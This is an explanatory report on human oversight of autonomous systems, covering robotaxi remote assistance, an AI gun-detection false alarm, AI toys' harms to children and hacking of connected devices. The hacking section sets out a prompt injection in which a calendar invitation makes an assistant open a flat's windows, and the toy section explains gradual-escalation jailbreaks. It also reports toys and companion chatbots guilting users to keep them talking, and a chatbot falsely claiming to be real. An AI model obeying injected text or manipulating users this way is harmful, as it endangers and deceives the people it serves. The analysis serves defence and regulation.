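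The car's own check on the advice it receives is one safeguard that should have rejected the answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote assistance as advice that the driving system can use or reject. Other companies make the same promise. Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026) says that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a way to do so safely.

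The car's check on the agent's answer may have looked for the wrong kind of danger. As an example of the check working, Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Sensors can detect a cyclist regardless of what an agent says. In Austin, the lane ahead may have been clear, and the danger was that a child might step into it. To reject the agent's "No", the car needed its own evidence that the signals were on, which is what it had asked the agent about.

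It could still have combined the answer with its own estimate. Suppose the car's cameras gave a 90% chance that the signals were active, and that agents get this question wrong once in 100 times. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083,

or about one in 12. That is far too high to drive past children. If a second agent, working independently, also answered "No", the chance would fall to about one in 1,090. These figures are invented, since Waymo has published neither the car's estimate nor its agents' error rate, and two agents looking at the same poor image might make the same mistake. But the costs are lopsided. A wrong "Yes" keeps an empty car waiting for a minute, while a wrong "No" could kill a child. When the car's evidence and the agent's answer conflict, it should stay where it is.

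### The Markey inquiry

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies with 14 questions about remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by his office, describes their replies. All seven refused to disclose how often staff step in. They also claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, which the report challenges by citing the Austin incident.

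The companies gave different reasons for withholding the rate. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, wrote that companies do not measure it in a standard way and that its numbers could mislead. Waymo called it a trade secret, and argued that the raw number of requests reveals little because its cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers. This is a fair objection to counting requests, but it does not explain why Waymo could not publish how many answers changed what a car did, or what share of those were wrong. Hubbard's California figures have since shown how often Waymo's staff help stopped cars, but nobody has published an error rate.

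Markey's office also asked about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the person. The table gives one-way delays in milliseconds and the distance a car would cover at 35 mph during each company's longest listed delay.

| Company | Usual delay | Worst case | Distance at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 | 7.8 m |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 | Not given | 2.3 m |
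| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 | Not given | 3.9 m |
| Nuro | 200 | Not given | 3.1 m |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Not given | 4.7 m |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 | 5.2 m |
| Aurora | Not given | Not given | – |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given | – |

According to the report, this spread suggests that each company sets its own safety threshold. There is indeed no federal standard. But the 300-millisecond danger level it cites comes from research on remote driving, and the report acknowledges that no study has found the delay at which remote assistance becomes dangerous.

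### Why delay matters less for advice

A car at 35 mph travels 15.6 metres a second, so in 250 milliseconds it covers 15.6 × 0.25 = 3.9 metres, a little less than its own length. For someone driving it remotely, that delay counts twice. The picture is 3.9 metres out of date when it arrives, and the car travels another 3.9 metres before the command to brake gets back. If the driver takes one second to react, the car covers

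15.6 × (0.25 + 1 + 0.25) ≈ 23.5 metres

before the brakes come on, compared with 15.6 metres for an equally quick driver in the seat.

When a remote agent only gives advice, the car still brakes and steers itself. If a child runs out while the agent is reading the prompt, the software has to react, however fast the agent's connection is. Many requests also come from cars that have already stopped, so a 250-millisecond delay adds no travel distance.

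The agent's thinking time matters more than signal delay. Waymo says the average wait for an answer is "a matter of seconds", and using US staff instead of overseas staff would save only a tenth of a second each way. The answer can go out of date during that wait. A closed road will still be closed, but a school bus can put out its stop arms while the agent is typing. Signal delay probably doesn't explain the mistake in Austin. The Waymo stopped for the bus, four cars went past before the agent replied, and the stop arms were still out when the Waymo moved off. The agent was in Michigan, so the use of overseas staff, which the report criticises, doesn't explain this mistake either.

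Tesla is the exception among the seven because its staff can drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.1 metres during a 250-millisecond delay, so the limit is sensible. Tesla's refusal to disclose its delays is harder to defend than Aurora's, because delays matter when Tesla's staff drive remotely. Waymo also has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training when it wrote to Markey.

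### The companies' defence

The companies argue that remote assistance is a backup for a vehicle that can drive safely without it. If nobody responds, an Aurora truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox wrote that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". Waymo's cars sometimes request help even when they could confidently proceed, so a request does not always mean that the car is stuck. Motional reported no crash or near miss that remote assistance contributed to, although its cars have typically also carried a human supervisor.

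Waymo's staffing levels support the claim that remote agents are not secretly driving its cars. In February 2026, the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Agents wait in a pool, handle a request that usually lasts seconds, then move to a different car. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's best-practice guide for remote assistance. Agents train on recordings of real events and must recertify every six months.

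This is a better use of people than the safety driver in Tempe. It requires a few seconds of judgement when a decision is needed, and the experiments on vigilance suggest that people can manage that much more easily than hours of watching. But an agent cannot help with mistakes the car's software doesn't detect, because the car won't request help. When it does request help, the agent's answer may be all that determines whether the car moves, as it apparently was in Austin. Wrong assistance can therefore make the vehicles less safe, even if the companies are right that they would be safe without assistance.

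People are also useful after something has gone wrong. When a Waymo struck a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later guided the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The collision happened too fast for the agent to prevent it.

### Remote operators in the home

The home humanoid NEO relies on people more heavily. Oitzman (2025) reported in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* that owners can schedule an operator from 1X to guide the robot through a chore it has not learned. This service, known as expert mode, also helps the robot learn. Unlike Waymo's agents, the operator controls the movement, so delay matters as it does in remote driving. If the robot's hand moves at half a metre a second and the round trip takes a quarter of a second, the hand travels 12.5 centimetres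 before even an operator with instant reactions can correct it, which is far enough to knock a pan off a stove.

NEO weighs 30 kilograms, has a soft body, and moves its joints with tendons meant to give way on contact. These features should make a small bump less serious, whoever is in control. They offer less protection from what the robot is carrying, which could be a load of up to 25 kilograms or a pan of boiling water. If the connection drops during a chore, the robot needs a way to hold the pan steady or put it down without help, since it cannot pull over like a car.

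An operator who is steering the robot has little chance to become complacent, but that may change as the robot improves. If 1X's software learns to handle most chores and the company gives each operator several homes to look after, the operator will go from steering a robot to watching several, which Mackworth's volunteers did badly. The owners will also be relaxing after months without a problem.

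The operator also has only the robot's view of the house. Owners can set "no go" zones, which keep the robot away from hazards as well as private rooms. They can also have it blur people's faces to protect their privacy, but the operator could then miss signs of pain that a carer in the room would notice.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

In October 2025, a gun-detection system made by Omnilert mistook a student's crisp bag for a weapon outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore. The school district's staff reviewed the alert and correctly rejected it, but armed police still came.

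Some early coverage gave the impression that the alert had summoned them directly. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, for instance, described officers rushing to the school after receiving it. The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) is different:

- 7:04 p.m.: The system issued an alert for review.
- 7:05–7:06 p.m.: Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police reviewed it and cancelled it.
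- 7:17 p.m.: The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The student told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the bag. Maryland's education inspector general later concluded that the principal had not seen the cancellation, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

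Human reviewers had therefore caught the error in about two minutes. This failed to stop the response because the principal and other staff had received the same alert "for awareness", and any of them could call for help. Cancelling the alert ended the process inside the software, but the principal still believed there was a gunman outside, and 11 minutes later she acted on that belief. Officers went even though a police facilitator had taken part in the review.

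The alert was an ordinary mistake. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* reported that Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way the student held it. The district runs the system on more than 7,000 cameras. If each camera produced one false alarm every ten years, staff would still have to reject about two a day. School officials said that the system had worked as intended. That makes sense only if the intended system includes the people who receive its alerts, and even with them included, the result was a child held at gunpoint.

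### What a human check needs

People catch errors more reliably when they have time. The Austin car created that time by stopping before it asked, but it should have stayed stopped longer. Software that hands over control at the last moment makes a person responsible without giving them time to act. Many hazards, such as a resident slipping in the bath, happen too fast for a person to intervene, so the machine has to be safe on its own in those cases.

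They also need the right information. A remote agent should see the seconds before the car stopped, since a single picture might not show a flashing light. The agent should also be able to answer "I can't tell". Showing the agent the car's provisional assessment is more debatable, because it adds evidence but could lead the agent to agree without looking. One solution is to ask for the agent's answer first and reveal any disagreement afterwards.

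The people who check alerts need enough authority for their decisions to take effect. In Baltimore County, the simplest fix would be to send the alert to principals only after a reviewer has confirmed it. In a real shooting, however, a two-minute review would delay a warning to the people nearest the gunman. If the district judges that too dangerous, it could require the police to check with the reviewers before sending officers with drawn guns, and make each cancellation as hard to miss as the alert. The inspector general recommended training staff and police twice a year and reviewing how many people receive alerts. Training would help, but a frightened principal may not remember it.

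Workload needs limits too, and the companies' practices vary. May Mobility gives its agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora's agents work 12-hour day or night shifts, with lunch and other breaks. Waymo judges its agents partly on handling time, which could reward quick answers over careful ones. It also plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars, which would need about 470 agents on duty at February's ratio, although it expects requests per mile to keep falling. Companies could check that agents are still paying attention by mixing in recorded cases with known answers, as airport X-ray machines do with images of fake weapons. This would keep agents used to seeing a "Yes" and would measure their error rate, which nobody has published.

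Finally, the machine needs a safe default for when the answer is late, missing or doubtful. The default beside a school bus is to stay stopped, but elsewhere a stopped car can be a hazard. After a mass shooting in Austin in early 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer had to get in and drive the car out of the way.

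## Children, dependent users and psychological harm

A remote agent looking at a school bus knows what a stop arm means, but a four-year-old alone with a talking toy bear can't tell a bad answer from a good one and may be the only person who hears it. The bear can harm the child without malfunctioning, either through what it says or through the attachment it encourages.

### Four kinds of harm

Dangerous advice is the harm closest to ordinary product safety, because it can cause physical injury. In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked Amazon's Alexa voice assistant for a challenge, and it suggested touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug, according to the BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny* (2021). Her mother was in the room, and the girl didn't try it.

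Just hearing sexual or violent content can distress or confuse a child. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* that NBC News found testers could easily get the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat, to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail.

A reviewer can spot both of these in a transcript. Emotional dependence is harder to see because every sentence in the conversation may be kind. A user is emotionally dependent when they rely on a device for comfort or company so heavily that they suffer without it or give up other things to keep talking to it.

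An AI toy can displace human contact even if the child never becomes attached to it. A toddler who talks to a toy for an hour has an hour less for parents, friends and other play. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, lists this loss alongside "false trust and friendship" in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) adds a concern about imagination, using the rule that a good toy is 90% child and 10% toy. A chatbot supplies the voice that a child would have to invent for an ordinary toy bear.

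### Who is least able to resist

Adults protect themselves from a bad answer by doubting it, checking it or switching the device off. Children do this less, partly because they tend to treat a talking machine as a social being. In *"Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now"* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot that an operator secretly controlled. An experimenter then put the robot in a closet while it objected. Most of the children later said it had feelings and could be a friend.

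Children also conform to robots. In *Children Conform, Adults Resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018), children aged seven to nine did an easy task, matching lines of equal length. They scored 87% alone but 75% when three small robots gave wrong answers aloud, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. Adults did not conform to the robots.

Most older people can judge a chatbot as well as anyone, but dementia or a stroke can take that ability away. Horwitz reported for Reuters in August 2025 that a flirtatious Meta chatbot had told a 76-year-old New Jersey man, cognitively impaired after a stroke, that it was real and had invited him to visit it at a New York address. He fell while hurrying to catch a train and died of his injuries.

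Distress may impair judgement that is sound at other times. People in a crisis may turn to a chatbot because it is available in the middle of the night, and one trained to be agreeable may go along with a hopeless thought that a friend would challenge.

### The PIRG toy tests

The best-known tests of AI toys come from the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. Its researchers bought four toys but could test only three, because one, Robot MINI, could not hold an internet connection (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*).

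The researchers asked each toy where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They brought up sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They also told the toys that they were leaving. If a toy had an age setting, they set it to five.

| | Curio's Grok, a plush rocket | Miko 3, a wheeled robot | FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear |
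|---|---|---|---|
| Price and advertised age | $99, ages 3–12 | $199, ages 5–10 | $99, no age given |
| Dangerous objects it helped to locate | Plastic bags | Plastic bags, matches | Plastic bags, matches, knives, pills |
| Mature topics in short exchanges | Usually changed the subject | Usually referred the user to an adult | Gave some information, then changed the subject |
| Mature topics in long conversations | Still refused to discuss real weapons | Kept too little memory for a topic to build | Discussed sex explicitly |
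| Goodbyes | Sometimes suggested more play | Sometimes objected or started a music video | Accepted them and offered to talk again |

The Kumma bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner chose another model. One conversation moved from the cartoon Peppa Pig to ideas for a date, and then the researcher mentioned "kink". The bear explained the term and asked about the user's preferences. In longer conversations, it went into explicit detail and introduced sexual themes that the researcher had not mentioned.

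When a researcher told the Miko 3 toy "I need to leave you now", it answered, "Oh, no. I really enjoy being with you." Asked how it would feel if the user left, it said it would be very sad. It also rewarded daily use with "gems". It sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", a shooting game for players of 17 and over, and then talked about the game to a supposed five-year-old.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after the report, and FoloToy stopped selling its Kumma bear, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The bear later returned to the market.

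Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes PIRG's tests of seven toys for its 2026 report. One toy, Kumma, now cut off inappropriate conversations, including long ones. The $120 GoLabs AI Panda gave a ten-point list of places to find knives. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" in December 2025. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Miko 3 was less likely than before to protest when users said goodbye, and that owners could now turn its chatbot off entirely.

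These tests show that the failures can happen but give little evidence of how often, because the testers were adults, some of them persistent, and the toys' answers to the same question varied. Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask about sex in the way they did. The failures involving dangerous objects are more worrying, because a five-year-old might ask where the matches are.

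In a January 2026 assessment, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, judged more than a quarter of AI toy responses unsuitable for children, according to *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026). That figure depends on which questions the testers chose, so it does not measure how often the toys give bad answers in ordinary play.

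No one company is clearly responsible for the failures. OpenAI told PIRG that it permits no users under 13, but it lets toy makers build on its models if they promise to keep minors safe. Da Costa reports in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that PIRG later found more than 20 toys running on models not meant for children, and that its researchers built a teddy-bear chatbot in 15 minutes.

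### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

A toy maker usually steers the model with hidden instructions, such as "You are talking to a five-year-old. Avoid adult topics." Each time the child speaks, the software sends the model these instructions and the conversation so far, and the model generates a reply that fits all of this text. If the instructions are 300 words long and the conversation adds 120 words a minute, the instructions make up 71% of the text after one minute and 4% after an hour.

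These percentages are only a rough guide, because models do not weigh every word equally. But Kenneth Li and colleagues found in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) that two chatbots drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They linked the drift to the model giving less attention to the opening instructions as the conversation got longer.

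The model's own replies add to the problem. When a toy answers one borderline question, its answer stays in the conversation as an example, which can make a slightly bolder answer more likely. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) showed in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* that users can exploit this by starting with harmless questions and escalating gradually. A child could do the same by accident, and a filter that checks one message at a time may allow every step.

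Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in *n* replies is 1 − 0.995<sup>*n*</sup>. That is about 5% for ten replies and 39% for a hundred.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long ones. Murray and colleagues connect this to the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His family has sued OpenAI.

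Makers can repeat the instructions with every message, check each reply with separate software, limit the length of a session or erase the toy's memory. Miko 3's poor memory protected it in 2025 because each question was almost a new conversation. But if a child mentions three times in a week that they were hurt at home, a toy without memory can't detect the repetition.

### What controlled studies have found

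The strongest trial of a companion robot was done with older people. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (2017), Moyle, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 28 Australian care homes, with 415 residents, to three groups. Residents in the first group spent 15 minutes with PARO, a robotic seal, three times a week for ten weeks. The second group had the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and the third had usual care.

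Residents given a working PARO, a robotic seal, talked to it and looked at it more than residents given one that was switched off. In video recordings, they also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents receiving usual care, but a standard agitation questionnaire found no difference between the groups. The benefits were therefore modest, and some came from having something soft to hold. PARO does not speak, so the trial provides no evidence about the risk of a robot giving bad advice.

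Claims about the benefits of talking companions rest on weaker evidence. New York State's Office for the Aging reported in 2023 that ElliQ, a tabletop companion, had reduced loneliness among its older users by 95%. The office had no comparison group, and people who disliked the device had less reason to keep using it and answer questions about it.

The best evidence of benefit to children comes from research on reading. Xu, Aubele and colleagues (2022), in *Dialogue with a Conversational Agent Promotes Children's Story Comprehension via Enhancing Engagement*, studied 117 children aged three to six. Children understood a story better when their reading partner asked them questions, and a software partner worked about as well as a human one. The software followed a planned set of questions about one story, so the result doesn't apply to toys that hold open-ended conversations.

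A robot can also encourage human contact. In *Improving Social Skills in Children with ASD Using a Long-Term, In-Home Social Robot*, Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues (2018) gave robots to the families of 12 autistic children for a month. The children became better at sharing attention with adults, even when the robot was absent. But the study was small and had no control group, and a caregiver took part in the daily sessions, which may explain much of the improvement.

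Evidence on dependence comes mostly from adults. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 adults to use different versions of ChatGPT for different kinds of conversation over four weeks. People who used it more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. However, the researchers did not assign how much people used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

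De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied replies closer to Miko's goodbyes in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of farewells with tactics such as guilt. In experiments with 3,300 adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People kept talking out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. This is good evidence that the tactics work on adults for a few minutes. No trial has followed children with open-ended chatbot toys long enough to show what happens to their friendships.

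### Regulators disagree about what counts as injury

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees toys, but it has said that most of this problem is outside its remit. Its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, told toy makers on 16 February 2026 that the agency's mandate had always concerned physical injury and that it was "not a content regulator" (*Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, 2026). He said it could not assess mental, emotional or psychological harm, or physical harm that a product's "physical characteristics or operation" did not directly cause.

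The law gives him a reasonable basis. The Consumer Product Safety Act defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, and does not mention mental health. But his distinction is hard to apply to a toy bear that helps a child find matches, because any resulting burn would be a physical injury and talking is how the bear operates.

Feldman also said that the agency's data showed no evidence of real-world injuries from AI in toys. That is some reassurance about severe, obvious harm, but weak evidence about other harms, because the agency relies heavily on hospital records. A doctor who treats a child burned by a match will probably never hear that a toy bear was involved. Hospital records also miss cases where a toy has replaced a friend, because children aren't taken to an emergency department for that.

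Two states have instead temporarily banned chatbot toys for children. On 24 November 2026, New York's governor signed a five-year ban on the manufacture, distribution and sale of chatbot toys marketed to children of 12 and under, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*). It takes effect on 22 February 2027, after the Christmas shopping season. Giella reports that California's four-year moratorium starts earlier, on 1 January, and covers toys designed for children under 16.

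California also regulates chatbots outside toys. A law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors every three hours to take a break. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the governor signed further bills in September that include limits on chatbot sessions.

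Under the European Union's new toy regulation, Regulation (EU) 2025/2509, toys must not endanger children's health, including their mental health. The regulation doesn't ban digital toys, but makers must consider children's mental health when they assess the toys' risks. It came into force in January 2026 but applies only from August 2030. It doesn't specify how to measure risks to mental health, and Europe's existing toy standards mostly concern mechanical, fire and chemical hazards.

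The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This protects older people with dementia as well as children. The New York and California toy bans don't protect older people, and Amazon kept selling AI companions marketed to adults after it removed most of the children's toys.

### A ban, standards or parental choice

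Supporters of a ban argue that nobody knows the long-term effects and that children should not be used to find out. R.J. Cross, PIRG's lead researcher, says the full effects may not be clear until the first generation raised with AI companions grows up. Alilo's second failure also suggests that some makers will not fix their toys when asked.

A ban also removes toys that have improved and leaves the same chatbots available on a tablet. A ban based on how toys are marketed may be easy to evade. More than 155 child safety groups and experts, who asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales, found toys advertised for three-year-olds with age settings of 16 to 18.

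The argument for standards is that Kumma's maker fixed the toy's worst failures within a year, so other makers could too. Feldman wants industry to develop the standards through the committee that writes the main US toy standard. Retailers have already begun setting their own requirements. Amazon now requires sellers of AI toys to get approval in advance, and Walmart blocks connected toys that lack its required certification. Neither has published a test that parents can examine. Senator Steve Padilla, who introduced California's moratorium, presents it as time to write proper protections, which makes the ban a step towards standards.

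Some subjects are better left to parents than others. When testers asked about God, the toys gave cautious answers that some parents would welcome and others would resent, and regulators should not settle that disagreement. But parents can only choose well if they know what the toy does. Teresa Murray of PIRG points out in ConsumerAffairs' *AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns* that parents would notice a broken toy but may miss a bad conversation. Curio gave parents full transcripts, but Miko's app reported 19 minutes of use in a week when testers had used the robot for over an hour, and the app's paid time limits did not apply to the robot.

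The case for banning AI toys is strongest for the youngest children, who are least able to report a problem and can get the benefits of a reading partner from an adult. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media advises against these toys for children under 5 and urges "extreme caution" for ages 6 to 13. Standards that cover every device would probably protect a 12-year-old who already uses chatbots at school more than a ban on AI toys would.

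### What a pass-or-fail test would measure

US law limits lead in children's toys to 100 parts per million. A laboratory can test the toy for lead rather than test children for brain damage, because decades of research have linked the two. A laboratory could measure a toy's conversation in much the same way, but for some harms there is no research linking them to what a toy says.

| Harm | What a laboratory could measure | What it would miss |
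|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | How often the toy helps a child find or use a dangerous object | Dangers the script leaves out |
| Sexual or violent content | How often it gives explicit answers, and after how many turns | Milder content that upsets a particular child |
| Emotional dependence | How often it claims to be sad, offers rewards or delays a goodbye | Whether the child becomes dependent |
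| Displaced contact | Almost nothing | How the child's time with other people changes |

A safety test for AI toys would need hour-long conversations that use children's own wording and include mishearings, and it would need many repetitions. The prompts would have to stay secret so that makers could not train their toys to pass. Each harm would also need its own result. In 2025, the toy Kumma would have passed on how it handled goodbyes but failed badly on sexual content, and an average score would have hidden that failure.

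A regulator could set pass marks for dangerous advice and explicit content now, since few people would defend either in a toy for five-year-olds. As a precaution, it could also prohibit toys from making children feel guilty for saying goodbye, because that behavior serves no useful purpose.

Dependence and displaced contact require a trial. Researchers could copy the PARO design by giving some families a talking toy and others the same toy with its chatbot switched off, then comparing the children's friendships, language and time with their parents months later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference, 0.2 standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need

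*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> / 0.2<sup>2</sup> = 392 children,

or 784 in all, before allowing for families who drop out. The researchers would also have to decide how much attachment is too much, since children cry over lost teddy bears that have never said a word. For a care-home resident with few visitors, the acceptable amount might be higher.

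## Hacking and surveillance of connected devices

Most of the machines described so far, from talking toys to driverless taxis, connect to the internet. Makers use the connection to send updates, and remote staff use it to help, but a stranger can also use it to operate a machine or watch people through its cameras.

### From a calendar invitation to a window motor

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked their own accounts on assistants that run on Google's Gemini language models. In one test, a calendar invitation led the assistant to open the windows of a flat. The attack passed through four layers:

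1. **Network.** The invitation arrived like any other. Sending it required the target's email address but no password.
2. **Language model.** The user asked the assistant about upcoming events. To answer, the model read the invitation, which contained text worded as an instruction, and followed it.
3. **Planner.** The assistant splits each job into tasks and passes them to specialised programs, including one that controls home devices. It told that program to open the windows.
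4. **Motor.** The home system received a valid command from an authorised account, and the window motor ran.

No part of this system broke. An engineer who inspected the motor or the network connection afterwards would have found nothing to repair.

The technique is prompt injection, in which a model treats text it reads as an instruction. It is difficult to prevent because the model receives the maker's instructions, the user's question and the stranger's invitation as one sequence of text. Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so a customer's name that looks like a command does no harm. Language models have no equally reliable separation. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in other people's documents, but it will not always ignore them.

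Text can also reach a robot through its camera. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company VicOne at a conference in Taiwan. VicOne's researchers had trained a robot dog to make a heart shape when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and to take a fighting pose when it saw a boxer. When they put a flyer with words about combat in front of the woman's picture, the dog raised its fists. The demonstration is weak evidence about robots on sale, because VicOne sells robot security and trained the dog itself. But a home robot's cameras will constantly pick up words written by strangers on letters, packaging and television screens.

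### What Google changed

Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attacks, including ones that turned on a boiler, controlled lights, revealed the subjects of a user's emails and streamed video of the user. They rated 73% of the threats as high to critical risk, although their written list puts 10 of the 14 (71%) in that range.

The ratings combine the severity of each attack with its "likelihood", an average of six scores from 0 to 3. A typical attack needed ordinary equipment (3), a competent hacker (2), no particular timing (3), the target's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a routine question from the user (2). These scores average 2.5, which counts as "very likely". The likelihood score measures how easy an attack is, not how many people will try one.

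The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. By late June, the company had deployed extra user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and software to detect injected instructions. Google said it had validated these defences through extensive internal testing. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on its live products.

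Nassi and colleagues also estimated, but did not measure, that their proposed safeguards would reduce the risks to between very low and medium. They assumed that an attacker would then need doctoral-level expertise, specialised computers, inside knowledge of the safeguards and months of work. Those assumptions lower the average score to 7/6, or 1.17, just under the 1.2 at which an attack becomes "moderately likely". If a merely competent hacker could carry out the attack, perhaps with help from an AI model, the score would rise to 1.33, above that threshold.

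User confirmations, like other human checks, become less reliable once people get used to approving harmless requests. A stricter safeguard is a fixed rule that blocks commands to windows, doors and heating after the assistant has read a stranger's text, until the user asks for the action directly. Because the rule is enforced outside the model, it works even if the text completely fools the model.

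Such a rule would suit a calendar assistant better than a home robot, which would trigger it every time the post arrived. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, organise their review of more than 500 papers around the problem that each capability a machine gains also gives attackers something new to exploit. For example, being able to read labels makes a robot more useful for fetching medicine, but also makes it easier to mislead with a false label. Independent limits on the robot's motors therefore matter more, because they apply no matter who gives the command.

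### A mower with a shared password

An attacker can take control of a connected device by logging in to it, without having to fool a language model. On 7 May 2026, the security researcher Andreas Makris published a report on Yarbo's garden robots, which include lawnmowers. According to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026), every robot had the same built-in administrator password and a remote-access connection that its owner could neither see nor properly control. Someone who got into one robot could effectively reach the whole fleet.

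An intruder could find out where the mowers' owners lived, collect their Wi-Fi passwords, watch through the cameras, and re-arm a mower after someone had pressed its emergency stop. Makris demonstrated the danger on Sean Hollister, a reporter for The Verge, who lay on the ground while the 200-pound machine climbed onto his chest. Landymore quotes Hollister's account in *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man*.

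Yarbo (2026) confirmed that the core findings were accurate. It temporarily disabled the remote connections, reset the passwords and promised each robot its own credentials. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory on further flaws. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-10557 Detail*, Yarbo's phone apps contained login details that were identical for all users and devices, and anyone could extract them. CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026) warned that an attacker could potentially use the flaws to send commands to the fleet. Yarbo says it has since deployed more fixes. Malwarebytes praised Yarbo's openness but objected that the company had kept a remote-access connection, with better controls, instead of letting owners remove it.

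Researchers have publicly disclosed many weaknesses of this kind. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a hacker group's database of disclosed flaws, launched on 2 December. Attackers could exploit 167 of its 255 robot-specific flaws (65.5%) over a network with no login and no action by the user. Only 127 had confirmed evidence of a fix. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, although this is not a count of attacks. The database contains only what researchers chose to examine and publish, so the percentages may not hold for robots in general.

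### Why attackers defeat estimates based on chance

Safety engineers often estimate how frequently a part will fail by chance. Suppose each of 10,000 mowers has a fault that starts its blades unexpectedly once in 100,000 hours, and that someone is within reach 1% of the time. With all the mowers running, the expected number of dangerous starts per hour is

10,000 × (1/100,000) × 0.01 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000 hours.

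An attacker with a shared password could start all 10,000 devices at once, and someone would be within reach of about 100 of them. An attacker who could also watch through the cameras could wait until a person came close before starting a device, so the engineers' figure of 1% would no longer apply.

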